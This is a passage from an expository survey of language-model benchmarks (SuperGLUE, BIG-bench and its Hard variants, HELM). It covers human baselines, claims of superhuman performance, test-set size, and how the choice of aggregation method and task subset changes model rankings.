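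| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 6,000 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 |
| Average | | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 18.3 |

BERT averaged 69.0 when fine-tuned only on each task's own examples. For the 71.5 in the table, the researchers first trained it on a related task. They used MultiNLI for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and SWAG, a dataset about choosing what happens next, for COPA. The results table shows gains of 1.6 points on BoolQ, 7.4 on RTE and 3.2 on COPA. On CB, F1 rose by 9.0 and accuracy by 6.8. The paper's text gives different figures, including 8 points for COPA. The largest gains were on CB and RTE, which are inference tasks with little training data, after training on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. They are therefore evidence of transfer only between closely related tasks.

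For WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD, Wang and colleagues took estimates of human performance from earlier papers, including Nangia and Bowman's for RTE. For the other tasks, they hired non-expert workers at an average of $23.75 an hour. Workers practised on up to 30 examples and could check their answers. Only those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median went on to the real test. Five workers then labelled each of 100 random test items, or all 146 in WSC, and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

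SuperGLUE allows any method but restricts the use of the test data. Teams can submit at most twice a day and six times a month. They may not use the unlabelled test items in development or let a system share information between test items. For WiC, they may not use the structured dictionary data that its labels came from. To appear on the leaderboard, they must cite every dataset they used.

Teams must also submit answers for two diagnostic sets that do not affect the average. One is GLUE's diagnostic set with two labels instead of three. The other, Winogender, consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Its gender parity score is the share of pairs for which the system gives both examples the same answer. A system that always gives the same answer gets 100% parity but only 50% accuracy, so the parity score is informative only alongside accuracy.

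### What selecting against BERT does to comparisons

SuperGLUE includes only tasks that BERT did badly on and people did well on, so the gap of 18.3 points between them at launch is larger than it would be on a typical set of language tasks. This selection can also inflate a later model's lead over BERT. Some of BERT's failures on these tasks may be peculiar to BERT, and a model with different weaknesses would avoid them without being better in general. If that model were worse than BERT at a rejected task such as PAWS-Wiki, its SuperGLUE score would not reflect that.

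Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects for single test items in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a chosen "adversary" model's internal representations of the items. It then removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few such items remain. They ran it with 18 adversaries on four datasets, and tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

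Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI development set, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and models built on the same pretrained network as the adversary did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which the human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most disputed labels.

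SuperGLUE's makers selected whole tasks, each of which still contains many easy items, so the distortion is probably milder. But a task that is hard for one family of models can be easy for another. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) compares encoders (fine-tuned BERT-style networks) with much larger general language models. On a Latvian version of COPA, the best general model scored 96.9 and the best encoder 52.5, on a scale where guessing gives 0. The general models did not consistently beat the encoders on the other tasks. COPA's 26-point gap at launch was therefore partly specific to BERT and its relatives.

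### Passing the human baseline in January 2021

Two systems passed the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE in January 2021. As Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Google's T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January and Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 a day later. DeBERTa's 90.3 came from an ensemble, a combination of several trained models, but a single DeBERTa model also passed the human score, with 89.9.

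Microsoft called this a milestone but wrote that the model had by no means reached human-level language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. Less than two years after SuperGLUE's launch, Samuel Bowman, who worked on both suites, told VentureBeat there was no reason to believe it could detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin.

### Were the systems superhuman?

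In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how systems were compared with people. By then people ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. The best of the top five SuperGLUE systems beat people on six of ten datasets, counting the two diagnostic sets.

One of those six wins, on the Winogender diagnostic set, is meaningless. The top-ranked system, Vega v2, has a parity score of 100.0 there, against 99.3 for people, but it scores −0.4 on the other diagnostic set, which is no better than guessing. SuperGLUE's simple word-averaging baseline got the same two scores at launch. Vega v2's developers may just have submitted filler answers for the diagnostic sets. The other five wins are among the eight tasks that count towards the average.

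On three of these five, people and systems answered different numbers of items.

| Task | Items answered by people | Items answered by systems | Best system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | 3.4 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | 2.8 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | 2.4 |
| MultiRC | 166 (all) | 166 | 7.8 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 (all) | 10,000 | 4.7 |

People's 89% on BoolQ was measured on only 100 items, which gives it a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the 3.4-point lead could be chance. An error of 6 points on BoolQ would move the human average by about 0.8 points, more than DeBERTa's lead in 2021. People's 100% on COPA, also measured on 100 items, is compatible with a true rate of about 97%, so it does not show that they are better than the best system, which scored 99.4%.

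Sampling is a weaker explanation for the systems' leads on MultiRC and ReCoRD, where people answered the full test sets and the leads are largest. But the ReCoRD workers earned on average $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported what the MultiRC annotators earned. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay led to careless work. They have no direct evidence of this, and testing it would require repeating the task with better-paid people.

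Mistakes in the official answers could also explain part of the lead on MultiRC. In one question, "Mass of the object" is marked true and "The object's mass" false. In another, about a man who died at 81, "80 years old" is marked true. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a system trained on thousands of similar examples might gain some by learning patterns in the dataset's labels. In CB, for example, the label is usually "false" when the clause follows "I don't think", even where the speaker is only unsure. Declerck and colleagues looked for faulty items but did not estimate how common they are, so their examples cannot show how much of the lead comes from errors.

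Twenty-five people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen took part in a small experiment with six WiC items. The majority disagreed with the official label on three of them. One asks whether "fall" has the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". The official answer is yes, but 17 of the 24 people who answered said no. The items were not a random sample, but they help explain why people scored only 80% on WiC. The scoring may also have lowered that figure, because the WiC estimate averages individual scores, while most other tasks use a majority vote.

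Declerck and colleagues conclude that these results provide no real evidence of superhuman ability, nor any that people are still better. The leaderboard does show that fine-tuned systems matched SuperGLUE's official answers about as well as small groups of briefly trained workers did. For a fairer comparison, the researchers recommend training and paying people properly and publishing each person's answers along with details of who they were.

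### Four criteria for a sound benchmark

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) set out four conditions a benchmark should meet and wrote that they knew of no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task that met all four.

**Validity.** A better score should mean that the system is better at the task, across the full range of language the task involves. SuperGLUE's diagnostic set gives reason to doubt that its main score meets this standard. In the talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman (2020) pointed out that Google's T5 model was close to people on the main average but 10 points behind them on the diagnostic set, which includes pairs such as "I ate pizza with some friends" and "I ate some friends". By 2023 the best of the leading systems had reduced this gap to about 4 points, so the main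 score had exaggerated how close the earlier systems were to people, at least on these constructions.

Test items should have correct and unambiguous answers. SuperGLUE's makers kept only CB examples with more than 80% agreement among annotators, but its MultiRC and WiC tasks contain many doubtful labels. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20% of examples in several inference datasets to be significantly ambiguous. They give the toy example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". People answer such questions with their own judgement, but a trained model can learn which answer most annotators give, so it could score higher than every individual person without understanding the sentences better.

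A test set should be large enough to detect any difference that matters. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. SuperGLUE's test sets are far too small for this. Its WSC test set has 146 items, and the top five systems in 2023 scored between 95.9% and 98.6% on it, a difference of four items. Larger test sets are expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

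A benchmark should favour a system without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal one that has them. SuperGLUE does measure one such bias, since teams must submit Winogender answers to see their test results. But the Winogender result does not count towards the average, so developers can ignore it without lowering their score, and most papers that report SuperGLUE scores leave it out. According to Bowman's talk, T5 was ten times more likely than people to let irrelevant gender information affect its answer.

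SuperGLUE therefore clearly fails on statistical power and falls short on the other three. Its small test sets mattered less at launch, when BERT scored 18 points below people, than they did once the leading systems were within a point or two of each other.

Bowman and Dahl argue that making tests harder by collecting items that current models get wrong would not solve this. Doing so removes from the test any skills already mastered by the model used to select the items, and it rewards new models for making different errors as well as fewer. They prefer better-written items, more careful checking and larger test sets. In the 2020 talk, Bowman doubted that anyone could soon build another suite like GLUE, because models might be improving faster than researchers' ability to write hard tests.

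### Who still uses the suites

Researchers still used both suites in 2025 and 2026, mostly to compare small models or training methods under controlled conditions. *UltraBERT* (2026) and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) present new encoders and report GLUE scores alongside results on newer tests, such as search and retrieval. *CrossMean* (2026) uses four or six GLUE tasks to test a way of merging several fine-tuned models into one. *All You Need is One* (2025) compares light fine-tuning methods on six SuperGLUE tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses seven tasks from the two suites to compare kinds of pretraining text.

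GLUE is still useful for comparing small models, although the best systems surpassed human scores on it long ago. In *ModernELECTRA*'s comparison, an encoder with 32 million parameters averages 83.5 on GLUE and one with 68 million averages 87.2.

GLUE's design has also spread to other languages. *ltzGLUE* (2026) is a suite for Luxembourgish. Its fine-tuned encoders clearly beat prompted general models at judging whether a sentence is acceptable. For a language with little text online, such a suite can still show differences between current models.

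Many of these studies no longer use the private test labels. *CrossMean* and *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) report scores on GLUE's development sets, whose labels are public. *ModernELECTRA* reports the best development score from a search over many training settings, and Fregonara and colleagues showed that this practice inflates scores. The 68-million-parameter encoder's average of 87.2 is therefore not comparable with the human average of 87.1, which came from the private test sets and included WNLI, a task missing from the encoder's average.

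## Collecting tasks from many contributors: BIG-bench and its successors

SuperGLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas and then chose eight tasks themselves, whereas the organisers of BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, 2022) let anyone write and submit a task. The suite launched with 204 tasks from 132 institutions. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* puts the number of authors at 444, while later accounts put it at 450.

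### What the open call changed

Reviewers judged each submission against ten criteria. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a task had to make sense to people, be unsolved by current models, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The tasks include finding the one move that wins a chess game, guessing a film title from a row of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial. The organisers kept accepting tasks after the launch.

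BIG-bench uses zero-shot and few-shot prompts, so contributors need to write only the test questions, not the training sets for fine-tuning that GLUE and SuperGLUE include. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that the organisers accepted small tasks to widen the range of topics and to let specialists contribute without organising large-scale labelling. The open call also brought in tasks in languages other than English.

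Small tasks give imprecise scores. On 100 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) analysed the published results after dropping tasks with fewer than 100 examples and tasks on which every model scored zero. These and other exclusions left 134 tasks.

Contributors could use either of two formats. The simpler format is a file of questions and correct answers, and the software compares the model's output with those answers. A programmatic task is a short Python program that sends text to the model and scores the response. It can also retrieve the probability the model assigns to a given answer, without requiring the model to generate text.

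### The human raters and the launch results

The organisers also gave the tasks to people, who could search the internet. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes these raters as relevant experts, but their scores suggest that expertise varied. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the average rater scored roughly 61%, the best rater 100% and the best model around 76%, with 25% expected from guessing.

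The best model beat the average rater on some tasks, but no model beat the best rater on any, so whether a model had passed "human performance" depended on which human score it was compared with. The best rater's score is very hard to beat because it can come from a different person on each task and tends to rise as more people take part.

The launch tests covered OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Google's BIG-G family, with models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. To combine results across tasks, the organisers rescaled each task's scores so that 0 meant poor performance and 100 very good performance. Experts would be expected to score close to 100. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models averaged less than 20.

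Scores rose with model size, though slowly on many tasks. On multiple-choice tasks with three solved examples in the prompt, BIG-G's average accuracy went from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to about 42% with more than a hundred billion. Synced lists several other findings:

- Larger models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched more closely how often they were right.
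- Social bias often increased with size when the context was ambiguous, and could decrease when it was clear.
- On some tasks, scores stayed low until models reached a certain size and then jumped. Whether such a jump appeared depended on details of how the task was specified.

The last finding is a reason for caution about the whole suite. If one reasonable way of writing a task can produce a sudden jump and another a gradual rise, the shape of the curve reflects the contributor's choices as much as the model.

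### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (2022) is a selection of the tasks on which models still trailed people. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the filters. A task stayed in only if it met all of these conditions:

- It had at least 103 examples and no more than three subtasks.
- Human raters had done it.
- It used multiple choice or required an exact match with the correct answer.
- The best reported model did not beat the average human rater.

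Twenty-three tasks passed, ranging from evaluating logical expressions to recognising sarcasm. Two of them, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in three versions each, so *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 27 subtasks, with 6,511 questions in all. An average over subtasks gives each of these two tasks three times the weight of each of the other 21.

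The 23 tasks were chosen because no model in the original results had beaten the average rater on any of them. Those models had been asked to answer directly. BIG-Bench Hard then used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With such prompts, PaLM passed the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on program code as well as text, passed on 17. PaLM had been among the models in the original results and had not been trained further.

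A shuffled-objects problem shows why writing out the steps could help. Ann holds a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cara a green one. Ann and Ben swap, then Ben and Cara swap. A model that has to name the holder of the red ball immediately must work through both swaps before it produces its first word. If it writes that Ben has the red ball after the first swap, it can use that sentence to work out that Cara has it after the second.

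It is less clear that models follow the reasoning they are shown. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with logically invalid reasoning raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard about as much as examples with valid reasoning. The benefit may therefore come largely from writing intermediate text, and less from the quality of the reasoning in the examples.

The size of the improvement from step-by-step prompting is also partly due to the filter, which kept tasks on which direct answers did badly. Those tasks are likely to include ones that need several steps. Selecting SuperGLUE tasks on which BERT did badly raised the same problem. Step-by-step prompting would probably have helped less on a random selection of BIG-bench tasks.

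### When a low score shows a missing skill

The launch results showed that the models did not solve these tasks when asked in one particular way, but PaLM did have the skill to solve ten of them. Similarly, T0's low score on HellaSwag rose by 24 points when researchers removed the instructions.

How a test presents the answer options can matter even more. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, on HellaSwag in two ways. When they put each possible continuation in a separate prompt and compared the probabilities, OPT scored 79.1%. When they listed all four options in one prompt, like an exam question, with five solved examples, it scored 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

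*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) uses a stricter rule for calling a skill absent. Its experiments add new abilities to two small models, so the researchers first had to establish which abilities the models lacked. For six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, they decided in advance to call a skill absent only if the model scored no more than five points above chance in every one of several conditions. These include direct answers on two sets of questions, step-by-step prompting with the standard examples, the same prompting with a looser rule for when the model stops writing, and a prompt that spells out the algorithm. A subtask on which only step-by-step prompting works goes into a separate category.

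The five-point threshold favours the model. With 250 two-option questions, a model that guesses has a margin of error of about six points around 50%, and every extra condition gives it another chance to pass by luck. The rule is therefore more likely to credit a model with a skill it lacks than to wrongly declare a skill absent. An untried prompt might still work, so "absent" means absent under the conditions tested.

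### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar kind of reasoning, such as deduction over many steps, tracking objects through a long text, or learning a new rule from examples. It has 4,520 questions, with 200 for every task except one, which has 120 (*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, 2026).

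The suite's main score is a harmonic mean. For k tasks with accuracies a₁ to aₖ, this is

H = k / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₖ).

Low scores pull the harmonic mean down more than they do the ordinary average. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Since a single zero would bring the whole score to zero, the suite adds a small constant to every accuracy before taking the mean.

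At launch, the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8, and the best model specialised in reasoning had 44.8. The best micro averages, taken over all questions, were 23.9 and 54.2 respectively. Nearly all the tasks are the same size, so the micro average is close to the ordinary average over tasks. The harmonic mean is much lower because even the best models did very badly on some tasks.

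The newest results come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters | Micro average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 21.9 |
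| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 19.3 |

The figure to compare with 74.4 is 54.2, so the improvement on the best launch result is about 20 points. It is easy to compare 74.4 with the better-known 44.8 instead, which would make the improvement look like 30 points, because the model's public description, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the same scores but not how they were averaged. Stronger models probably score higher, since Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

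The Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Gemma 3, according to the model description, did not. This may partly explain why the smallest Gemma 4 slightly outscored a model more than ten times its size, although the two generations differ in many other ways.

Low scores on the harder suite need the same careful interpretation as before. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports how often the scoring software could not extract an answer from a model's output. These failures lower the accuracy, so the last column below divides each model's accuracy by the share of outputs from which the software extracted an answer.

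| Model | Average accuracy | Harmonic mean | No answer extracted | Accuracy on extracted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 3.1 | 42.9 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2 | 5.5 | 34.9 | 26 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1 | 4.0 | 58.3 | 46 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B have almost the same average accuracy, but for different reasons. Llama nearly always gave an answer but was usually wrong. GPT-OSS was right on 46% of the answers that the software could extract, but more than half of its outputs yielded none. Its outputs were typically nine times as long as Llama's, so many of them may have hit a length limit. The 46% overstates its ability if the questions it finished were the easier ones. Even so, its average accuracy of 19.1% is a poor measure of what GPT-OSS can do. The harmonic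 mean is even worse, putting it at less than half of Llama's score.

A low score can also overstate a small model's ability. *ReSyn* (2026) compared models of around 7 billion parameters with a rule that always gives the most common correct answer for each task. An ordinary chat-trained model scored below that rule. The best of the researchers' own models scored 14.29%, a relative improvement of about 27% over the chat-trained model, which therefore scored roughly 11%. Scores in this range are not evidence of reasoning unless the evaluator also reports what such a rule would score.

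All three suites were built to find tasks that models fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 544 prompts that people find simple, in groups of four closely related ones. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across attempts and variants. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. The lower figure may still be more useful to someone who relies on a model for routine work.

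### Predicting one task from the others

If scores on BIG-bench tasks were unrelated, evaluators would have to run every task to know how a model did on the suite. Ye and colleagues tested how well the scores can be predicted. They collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families on 313 tasks, counting subtasks as tasks. Each result lists the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and a score from 0 to 1. They then trained a small neural network to predict the score from the other four items.

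They measured success by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the real score, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average of all the real scores. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

With a random split of the results, R² was above 0.95 and the typical error was below 5 points on a 100-point scale. This is an easy test, because the training data can include a result for the same model on the same task with one more or one fewer solved example. In the hardest version, the researchers chose some model families and some tasks and hid every result that combined the two, and R² fell to 0.86. The network often predicted scores that were too high, and some of its predictions showed sudden jumps with model size that never happened.

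Even in that version, the network's training data included other families' scores on the hidden tasks and the hidden families' scores on other tasks. The study therefore does not show that anyone could predict scores on a task that no model had tried. R² can also be high just because a predictor captures which tasks are harder, which says little about the particular model. But the network predicted much better than simply adding an average effect for each model to one for each task, so it had learned more than which models are good and which tasks are hard. An error of 5 points is small compared with the range of all the scores, but too large for ranking two similar models.

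Ye and colleagues then looked for a small set of tasks that could predict a new model family's results on the rest. They averaged the results over 30 ways of holding out model families. A set of eight tasks, the best of 5,000 random sets, did as well as BIG-Bench Hard, which they counted as 24 tasks. Even sets of 16 tasks picked at random matched it. In one case, predictions based on BIG-Bench Hard ranked a version of BIG-G with 2 billion parameters above GPT-3 Large, although GPT-3 Large ranked higher on the full suite.

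The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were chosen for their difficulty, with no claim that they would represent the full suite. Ye and colleagues got good results by grouping tasks with similar patterns of scores and taking one from each group, which suggests that variety matters more than difficulty when choosing a representative subset. But they had data from only six model families, three of them versions of BIG-G. Eight tasks chosen from 2022 results might also work poorly for models that reason before they answer.

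Such a small set of tasks can represent hundreds because scores across the tasks share much of their variation. Other researchers have applied factor analysis to BIG-Bench Hard and HELM scores to study this shared variation.

### Whether breadth can stand for general ability

"Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-bench, argued that suites like SuperGLUE test narrow skills and so miss unexpected abilities that appear as models grow. When a suite has more tasks from more kinds of contributors, it is harder for a model to score well with a few specialised skills, and someone is more likely to have tested what it cannot do. On this view, a broader suite comes closer to measuring general ability, even if it never measures it fully.

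Raji, Bender and colleagues had already argued against this idea in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. They compare the museum to GLUE and ImageNet, and write that the remedy "is not to add more rooms". They argue that a test of a general ability should choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, and that GLUE's makers did neither. Language understanding also draws on knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit.

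A finite set of tasks can in principle represent a much larger range, just as an opinion poll uses a sample to describe millions of people. Ye and colleagues found, for example, that scores on a few BIG-bench tasks predict scores on the rest. But a poll needs a defined population and a way of drawing people from it. BIG-bench's tasks came from whoever volunteered, and reviewers then rejected those that models could already solve. Because Ye and colleagues predicted scores on tasks from this same collection, their results don't show that it represents tasks outside it. They acknowledge that the collection may not reflect what people use models for.

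The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can define the population of tasks that "general ability" covers. A population could be defined as, for instance, all the requests an assistant receives in a month, and a random sample of a few hundred would then support a claim about all of them, but only for that assistant's users. This approach would be close to what Raji and colleagues recommend, which is to reserve benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated scope. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as test items that systematically cover one feature of language, analysis of a system's errors, and experiments that remove one component at a time.

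Even if their argument is correct, a broad suite has a more modest use as evidence against a claim of general ability. A model that fails a reasonable task under several kinds of prompt lacks something that a general ability would include.

### HELM's grid

For HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, Liang and colleagues first listed what they would like to evaluate and then chose what to include, so that readers can see what was left out. By contrast, they describe SuperGLUE and BIG-bench as collections of datasets, usually scored by accuracy.

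HELM lists scenarios and metrics. A scenario combines a task, a kind of text and a language, such as summarising news in English. A metric measures something people want from a system in that scenario. HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven groups of metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of core scenario and metric group. A further 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

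Measuring other properties alongside accuracy in the same scenario can reveal problems that accuracy alone does not show. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, the third-best result, but 38.9% when the researchers altered the text in small ways. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices.

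Before HELM, the 30 models in the study had results on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no dataset in common. Liang and colleagues tested all 30 with the same kind of prompt, containing five solved examples, and raised the average to 96.0%. The tests cost $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

Using one kind of prompt for every model may be unfair, since different models do best with different prompts. The researchers also left out step-by-step prompting and, citing BIG-Bench Hard, acknowledged that including it might have led to qualitatively different findings. HELM's scores therefore describe models under its standard conditions, and its low scores, like BIG-bench's, may understate what the models can do.

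HELM partly answers the objections of Raji and colleagues. Its makers chose scenarios from a stated plan, and their paper has a section on missing scenarios, metrics, models and ways of prompting, with examples such as questions in neglected dialects of English and measures of trustworthiness. The plan also makes it easy to see that all the core scenarios are in English. But the section can list only gaps that the makers thought of, and the grid gives no rule for weighting each cell in a claim about a model as a whole.

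Later additions have filled particular gaps. Mai and Attia (2025) introduced *HELM Long Context*, a separate leaderboard for models that accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its five tasks come from existing benchmarks and include answering questions about long documents and summarising them. Mai and Attia point out that a model may accept a long text but be unable to use it well, and that earlier models had failed even to find a single fact in one.

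## Combining task scores and judging whether differences are real

HELM produces dozens of results for each model, which makes it hard to say which of two models did better. For this reason, most suites also publish one aggregate score, but which model ranks first can depend on how that score is calculated.

### Working out a SuperGLUE score by hand

Wang and colleagues found no fair criterion for weighting SuperGLUE's eight tasks, so they weight them equally. They average the two metrics for any task that has two, then average the eight task scores.

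The table does this for the two simplest systems in their launch results. One follows a fixed rule on each task, normally giving the most common answer. The other is a bag-of-words model trained on each task's examples. It represents a text by averaging numerical codes for its words, so it ignores word order.

| Task | Commonest answer | Bag of words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 62.1 | −0.2 |
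| CB | (21.7 + 48.4) / 2 = 35.05 | (49.0 + 71.2) / 2 = 60.1 | +25.05 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 51.6 | +1.6 |
| MultiRC | (61.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 30.7 | (0.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2 | −30.5 |
| ReCoRD | (33.4 + 32.5) / 2 = 32.95 | (14.0 + 13.6) / 2 = 13.8 | −19.15 |
| RTE | 50.3 | 49.7 | −0.6 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 53.0 | +3.0 |
| WSC | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0 |
| Average | 47.05 | 44.45 | −2.6 |

The published averages are 47.1 for the system that learned nothing and 44.3 for the trained bag-of-words model, the latter slightly different from the hand calculation. Either way, the system that learned nothing ranks higher because of MultiRC and ReCoRD. On the other six tasks, the bag-of-words model leads by 56.9 to 52.1.

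One of MultiRC's two metrics is the F1 for the label "true". A system that always answers "true" finds every true answer, so its F1 of 61.1 implies that about 44% of the answers are true, which makes "false" slightly more common. But always answering "false" gives an F1 of 0, the same score the bag-of-words model got. If the fixed rule for MultiRC had been "false", the untrained system would have averaged about 43.2 and ranked below the trained one.

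ReCoRD has no most common answer because the options are names from each news story, so the rule for this task was to pick the name that shares the most words with the other options. The rule takes advantage of the task listing several forms of the same name, and it beat the bag-of-words model by 19 points.

Weighting tasks equally also gives some skills and test items more weight than others. Two of the eight tasks, CB and RTE, test natural language inference, so inference makes up a quarter of the total. Wang and colleagues class four others as question answering. Averaging scores within each of the four kinds of task, and then across the kinds, reverses the order of the untrained system (50.4) and the bag-of-words model (51.2). CB has 250 test items and ReCoRD has 10,000, so one CB item counts as much as 40 ReCoRD items.

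A system can score 47.1 on SuperGLUE without learning anything, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero. At launch, the best BERT system scored 71.5, which is less than halfway from 47.1 to a perfect score.

### One set of scores, three winners

An invented example with three models and three tasks shows how the choice of method can change the result.

| | Guessing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
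|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions | 50 | 70 | **90** | 72 |
| Four-option questions | 25 | **90** | 70 | 65 |
| Written answers | 0 | 35 | 30 | **50** |
| Plain mean | | **65.0** | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| Chance-corrected mean | | 53.9 | **56.7** | 49.1 |
| Harmonic mean | | 55.6 | 51.1 | **60.9** |
| Average rank | | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A chance-corrected score is 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c), where s is the model's score and c is the score from guessing. Guessing then scores 0, and a perfect score stays at 100. A point on a two-option task counts twice as much after correction as a point on a task with written answers, which benefits Model B. Corrected scores can also be negative, as when BERT's 64.3 on WSC becomes −2.3 because always giving the most common answer scores 65.1.

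The harmonic mean, which BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses, favours Model C because C has no very low score. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, also puts C first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) suggest using the geometric mean to keep tasks with more room for improvement from dominating the average.

The average rank uses only the order of the models on each task. This helps when tasks are scored on different scales, but it treats a lead of 2 points the same as a lead of 20. Dehghani and colleagues mention a version that gives models the same rank if their accuracies fall in the same one-point band.

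The right method depends on the purpose. The plain mean suits someone who will use a model equally often on all three tasks and values a point equally on each. The harmonic mean is better for someone who needs a model with no serious weakness. Evaluators should choose the method before they see the results, because in this example the developer of any of the three models could pick a method that ranks their own model first.

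### Changing the tasks changes the winner

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the formula. Dehghani and colleagues took the SuperGLUE scores of 55 models, most of them Transformer variants, and recalculated the plain mean for every possible subset of the eight tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 subsets of four tasks. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 orders disagreed.

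In a smaller comparison of ten designs, the Switch Transformer ranked first on the eight tasks combined, but the Universal Transformer ranked first on WSC, a mixture-of-experts model on WiC, and Adaptive Softmax on BoolQ and CB. A similar analysis of Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, found that BigBird had the best overall score without being the best on any single task.

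The researchers also measured how closely each SuperGLUE task's ranking of models matches the ranking by total score, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.648. If there are no ties, the two rankings have, on average, about 82% of model pairs in the same order.

These results are a reason not to name a single best model, but SuperGLUE still narrowed the candidates. Only six of the 55 models came first on four tasks, and three of the weaker designs did not reach the top five in any of the combinations listed. Many of the 55 models were closely related, so their scores are likely to be similar. Some of the changes in the top ranks may therefore be noise from small test sets rather than real differences in what the models are good at.

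### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

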